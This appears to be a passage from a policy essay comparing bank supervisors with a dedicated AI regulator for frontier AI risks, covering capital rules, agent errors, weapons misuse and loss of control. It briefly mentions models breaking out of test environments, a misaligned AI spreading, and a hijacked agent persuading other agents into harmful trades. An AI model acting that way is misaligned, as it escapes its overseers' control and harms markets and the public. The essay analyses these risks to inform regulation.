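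Supervisors have penalised banks more often for poor process than for the risk itself, as with the ECB's two climate penalties. But they sometimes press banks to reduce a risk as well as measure it. According to Menegat and Smoleńska, the ECB has asked banks to scale down their presence in Russia because of compliance and financial risks. Banks could not reduce their exposure to a dangerous AI model in the same way, because its effects would reach even those that declined to use it.

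### A thousandth of the harm

Suppose an AI accident has a 0.1% chance of happening in any year. It would cost one bank £2bn and society as a whole £2tn. The expected losses are

$$\text{bank: } 0.001 \times £2\text{bn} = £2\text{m a year}$$

$$\text{society: } 0.001 \times £2\text{tn} = £2\text{bn a year}$$

A rule designed to protect the bank therefore covers a thousandth of the harm. If a safeguard that removed the risk cost £50m a year, the bank would lose a net £48m a year by paying for it, but the benefit to society would be 40 times the cost.

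Counting losses across the whole banking system narrows the gap only a little. If forty banks each lost £2bn, their combined loss would be £80bn, or 4% of the damage. A supervisor responsible for financial stability would also count the harm to the economy if those banks stopped lending, so it would capture more than 4%. It still wouldn't count deaths or ruined harvests unless they caused losses in the financial system.

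The developer may not have enough reason to pay for the safeguard either, since it can't lose more than it owns. The test in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) is whether AI developers could pay damages of about $20bn, all or most of which insurers could feasibly cover. A developer that passed this test could still pay less than 1% of the damage in this example.

#### Events beyond the capital standard

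Bank capital leaves out rare accidents for a separate reason. Basel's 99.9% standard for credit losses requires a bank to be able to absorb its losses in 999 years out of 1,000. Take an accident that costs the bank an amount L and has a yearly probability p, and ignore the bank's other risks. Applied to this accident alone, the standard requires the bank to be able to absorb

$$Q = \begin{cases} L & \text{if } p > 0.1\% \\ 0 & \text{if } p \le 0.1\% \end{cases}$$

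If there is a 0.2% chance of a £2bn loss, the bank has to be able to absorb £2bn. If the chance is 0.05%, it doesn't have to be able to absorb any of the loss, even if the loss were £200bn. The accident in the example has a probability of exactly 0.1%, so it falls just outside the standard, but nobody could estimate such a probability precisely enough to know whether the standard covers it.

A real bank also holds capital against its other risks, so it might well survive a £2bn loss in an ordinary year. But the standard excludes the rarest events by design, however large the losses they would cause.

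Regulators could instead use expected shortfall, which is the average loss across the worst years. The Basel rules for market risk already use it, with a less extreme cut-off. If the accident has a 0.05% chance of happening each year, it happens in half of the worst 0.1% of years, so the average loss in those years is £1bn for a £2bn accident and £100bn for a £200bn one. This measure does reflect the size of a disaster, but regulators would have to estimate a loss that nobody has ever seen, and it still counts only the bank's own losses.

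### Matching tools to risks

| Risk | Tools that fit | Tools that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on banks | Attack tests and recovery exercises | Capital |
| Failure of an AI supplier | Direct oversight of critical third parties | Reviews of one bank's contract at a time |
| Correlated agents | Market-wide simulations and limits on what agents can do | Approval of each firm's agent separately |
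| Credit losses | Ordinary stress tests and capital | A special capital charge with no loss data behind it |
| Weapons misuse | Tests before release and a power to block it | Demands on banks, and private insurance |
| Loss of control | Continuous supervision inside the developer, with a power to stop work | Capital, recovery plans and reliance on incident reports |

Much of this sorting depends on whether anybody can undo the harm. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, show why by adapting the formula for expected credit loss to AI agents. (Both work in the Federal Reserve System but were giving their own views.) Their version is

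$$EH = PHA \times SGH \times BR$$

where EH is the expected harm, PHA the probability that an agent takes a harmful action, SGH the severity of the harm if it does, and BR the agent's "blast radius", or how much it can affect. Severity falls by the probability that somebody detects the error multiplied by the share of the damage they can then repair.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps a month in making payments, with a 0.01% chance of a harmful error at each step. The chance of at least one error in a month is $1 - 0.9999^{1000}$, or about 9.5%. An error could lose as much as £10m. If the bank detects 90% of errors and recovers 80% of the money from those, it avoids 72% of the harm, leaving an expected harm of about £270,000 a month. If payments are final once sent, the expected harm is about £950,000 a month, and better detection doesn't reduce it. Cutting the agent's limit to £1m reduces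 it to about £95,000.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only prevention works against irreversible harm, because they assume that nobody can intercept an irreversible action once the agent starts it. That assumption is too pessimistic for many banking tasks, since a bank that holds large payments for an hour can cancel them during that time. It seems about right for instructions on making a pathogen, which nobody can recall once they have spread.

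#### Attacks and supplier failures

Supervisors' existing cyber tools suit AI-assisted attacks on banks, but AI may shorten the time banks have to respond. Breeden (2026) said in *Agents of change* that openly available models may trail the most advanced closed ones by only four to eight months. If a restricted model finds a flaw in a bank's software today, the bank may have about that long to repair it before anyone can download a model that could find the same flaw. Supervisors therefore also need to check how quickly a bank repairs flaws between attack tests.

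If a bank runs out of money, deposit insurance protects its customers, and the largest banks have debt that can absorb losses so that they can keep operating. Breeden also pointed out that nothing comparable exists for a bank that has money but whose computers have stopped working. She asked whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption, and gave Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme as an example.

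Preparing for a supplier's failure requires exercises across many firms. In October 2026 an industry group simulated disruption to a global cloud provider, according to Business Quarter. In his August letter to the G20, Bailey asked technology providers as well as financial firms to prepare for simultaneous disruption through shared technology, according to *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026). Supervisors can require such preparation from suppliers designated as critical third parties.

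Finance is better protected here than most of the economy. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), other organisations that let outside AI systems process personal data have much more limited ways of managing the risk, especially across borders. A hospital could depend on the same model as a bank without any regulator checking how quickly the supplier could recover from a failure.

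#### Agents that act together

Nagaraj and Lee show that making firms use different AI models, the usual remedy for dependence on one model, may not be enough when agents respond to each other. Agents that copy each other more when markets are under stress can all sell at once, even if they run on different models. Agents also send each other messages in ordinary language, so an attacker who takes over one agent might use it to persuade others to make harmful trades.

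The result comes from a theoretical model with illustrative numbers, so it shows that the problem can arise but not how likely it is. It is still a good reason to simulate agents together instead of just counting how many firms use each model. Breeden has also suggested looking at market-wide guardrails, such as kill switches for trading by faulty models. Exchanges already do something similar when they halt trading because prices are falling too fast. But a kill switch would have to be selective, because turning off every agent would also remove those still willing to buy.

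#### Loans to AI companies

Bank capital is best suited to credit losses. Nagaraj and Lee explain that capital works because it is measured in the same unit as the loss and because later income can replace the lost money. If a bank loses £500m on data centre loans, £500m of capital absorbs the loss.

A lender's capital can protect it from an AI developer's bankruptcy, but it gives the developer little reason to test its models more carefully. The Bank of England's *Climate Change Adaptation Report 2021* (2021) likewise distinguished the consequences of climate change from its causes.

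#### Weapons and loss of control

Banks screen payments for signs of weapons financing under separate laws on financial crime. A bank might notice a customer making suspicious purchases of laboratory equipment, but it would not know whether an AI model had told the customer what to buy, and its supervisor could do nothing about the model. The tools that fit this risk are tests before release, limits on who can use the most dangerous abilities, and a legal power to stop a release, which the EU now has.

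Insurance can't fill the gap. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which generally favours insurance for AI, accepts that insurers will struggle to price or control criminal misuse. It estimates that private markets could bear catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. It considers losses beyond that all but uninsurable, including those from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes compulsory insurance for frontier developers, but not as a substitute for regulation.

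Loss of control fits bank supervision worst. When a bank's buffers fail, the central bank can lend it money. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, points out that no equivalent exists if a misaligned AI system spreads, so the outcome depends entirely on what people do beforehand. Incident reports are still useful because smaller failures can come first and serve as warnings, as they did when models broke out of their test environments in summer 2026. But a regulator that can only wait for reports is relying on the first serious failure being small.

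### The case for existing supervisors

Bank supervisors can start immediately, which is the best argument for relying on them. They have trained staff, access to confidential records and regular contact with every large bank. The Bank of England's forum for sharing information on frontier AI opened three months after Anthropic released Mythos to its partners. The ECB enforced its climate expectations without a climate law.

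New legislation can take much longer. The FCA's *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* gives the example of Buy Now Pay Later credit, which took about six years to come within the FCA's perimeter. In the meantime, the FCA used general consumer law in 2022 to get several lenders to change their contract terms.

This case is convincing for dangers that a bank can fix. Euro-area banks improved their climate assessments under pressure from the ECB. Those that had spent least on cyber security appear to have spent much more once the ECB announced its test. A new AI regulator would have little to add on whether a bank can restore its payment system.

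Some gaps remain even within finance. In June Breeden said that the Bank's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that people could not realistically approve everything an agent does. Seers (2026) reported this as a potential shift for the Bank, which had insisted for years that its existing frameworks were enough. The Bank may therefore need some new rules for agents in trading and payments, but it would be the natural body to enforce them.

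The argument is much weaker for developers. The FCA could act early on Buy Now Pay Later because consumer law already applied to the lenders. A bank supervisor has no comparable power over an unreleased model in a developer's data centre.

Supervisors could pressure developers through banks, for example by discouraging loans to those with poor safety records. But this looks no more promising than it did for carbon-heavy companies, which can still borrow, though at slightly higher rates.

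Measures that supervisors can adopt quickly are also easy to withdraw, and new officials withdrew the American climate principles after two years. Existing powers are therefore a good way to begin work on AI, but they give less assurance that the work will continue.

### The case for a separate body

The limit on which companies bank supervisors can inspect is the main reason to create a separate AI supervisor. Bank supervisors could hire experts, and a government could widen their mandate, but they would still need a new law to inspect a company that is neither a bank nor a supplier to one. Using existing supervisors would therefore not avoid the need for new legislation.

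Parliament could give the new powers to the Bank of England, which has experience of confidential supervision. That would save the cost of setting up another institution. But the Bank's officials would have to judge biological weapons risk alongside bank capital. Climate work was already contentious for central banks, and weapons risk would be much further from their usual work. A public mistake on weapons risk could also damage trust in the Bank's decisions about banks.

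Expertise is another reason for a specialist body. A supervisor that can't evaluate a model has to trust the developer's account of it, much as banks trusted climate scenarios they couldn't check.

Creating a new body doesn't automatically solve this. The EU's AI Office has strong legal powers but a small evaluation unit. A new body would also be exposed to politics. In 2025 the American government turned its AI safety institute into a centre focused on standards and innovation, and Mehta cites this as a reason for caution about relying on the centre to enforce safety rules. A separate institution would need a statute that sets out its purpose, powers and funding. Without one, it could lose its role as quickly as US bank supervisors dropped climate risk.

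*From Principles to Rules* (2024) proposes starting with broad duties, such as reducing the risks from frontier AI to an acceptable level, and having regulators closely oversee how developers meet them. The climate cases suggest that this could work, but only if regulators back the duties with deadlines and penalties, as the ECB did with its guidance and the American agencies did not.

#### Copying bank rules

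A separate supervisor could still borrow methods from bank regulation. Mehta proposes AI versions of six Basel mechanisms. The most important developers would face stricter rules, as the largest international banks do. They would also prepare plans for shutting down a dangerous model, as banks write "living wills" for their own failure.

The equivalent of risk-weighted assets is a score for how much damage a model could do:

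$$ECAR = C \times A \times R$$

The score is C × A × R, where C is the effective compute used to train the model, A is its autonomy and R is its reach. A and R each range from 0 to 1. Two models with the same C and an A of 0.9 can have very different scores. If one can use the developer's whole network and has an R of 0.6, it scores 0.54C. If the other runs in a sealed environment and has an R of 0.05, it scores 0.045C. The first would need about twelve times as much protection if requirements rose in proportion to the score. But the sealed model's score could jump within hours if somebody connected it to the network, so Mehta would recalculate scores whenever a model's reach changed and set a minimum R for the most capable models.

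Developers would also report how many hours people had spent trying to make a model misbehave, weighted by the testers' independence and access. In Mehta's illustrative weights, an hour with full access counts as 1 and an hour using only the public interface as 0.2. If the testers were equally independent, 300 hours with full access would count for more than 1,000 hours using only the public interface.

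These scores look more exact than they are. A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its shareholders' money, so an examiner can check one figure against another. Mehta acknowledges that AI capability has no such accounting identity and that the system could give false assurance. Banks also learned to lower their risk-weighted assets by choosing favourable assumptions, and a developer could similarly argue for a lower autonomy score. Basel responded to the banks by setting a floor for figures from their own models, at 72.5% of what the standard method gives.

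Supervisors would also have no loss records to help them decide how much protection a given score should require. The same problem stalled capital charges for carbon-heavy loans. Shutdown plans and stricter rules for the largest developers seem more promising for now because they don't depend on a precise measure of danger.

### A mixed design

The work is better divided by who can fix the problem. Bank supervisors would handle banks' defences, their use of AI agents, their suppliers' reliability and their loans. An AI supervisor would handle the training, internal use and release of models. Cyberattacks would involve both, because the AI supervisor may learn about a dangerous capability months before a criminal has it, and only the bank supervisor can make banks prepare.

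Mehta suggests that developers' own testers, outside researchers and government evaluators send such information to a public coordinator in a standard format. The coordinator would judge how serious each report was and pass it to a specialist group on cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, or theft and sabotage. Each group would already have a planned response. The coordinator would also look for patterns across companies. For instance, if the same method of bypassing safeguards worked on models from two developers within a short period, the coordinator would treat it as a shared weakness.

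Suppose an AI supervisor finds that an unreleased model can break into software that thirty banks use. It could tell the bank supervisor which software is at risk, how much skill an attacker would need and how soon other models might be able to do the same. The bank supervisor could then have the banks and the software maker repair the flaw. The repair would not require the model's weights or the developer's training methods.

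Bank supervisors would also have to pass information to the AI supervisor. If several banks reported that their fraud-screening agents had started approving the same kind of false payment, their supervisor might suspect the underlying model. The AI supervisor could then ask the developer what had changed and warn customers outside finance.

Each transfer creates a risk of leaks, and even a short warning can show an attacker where to look. Because bank supervisors may share confidential information only for supervisory use, the law would have to make clear that AI supervision qualifies. Mehta also worries that a government could use the reports for surveillance or to pressure developers it dislikes. He proposes legal limits on how the reports are used, penalties for violating those limits, and a requirement that legislators periodically renew the system. These protections could also make developers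 more willing to report problems.

Dividing responsibility can leave nobody in charge. When the British bank Northern Rock suffered a run in 2007, the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority shared responsibility for financial stability, and critics later blamed part of the confusion on unclear leadership. Similarly, in an AI emergency, an AI supervisor might want to withdraw a dangerous model at once, while a bank supervisor might ask for two weeks because forty banks use it to screen payments.

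The AI supervisor should have the final decision on withdrawing a model, because a delay could harm people far beyond the banks. The bank supervisor would make sure beforehand that banks could switch to another model or work without one. The British authorities could rehearse withdrawing a widely used model in one of their AI exercises and include the AI Security Institute, whose model testing Breeden wants central banks to draw on.
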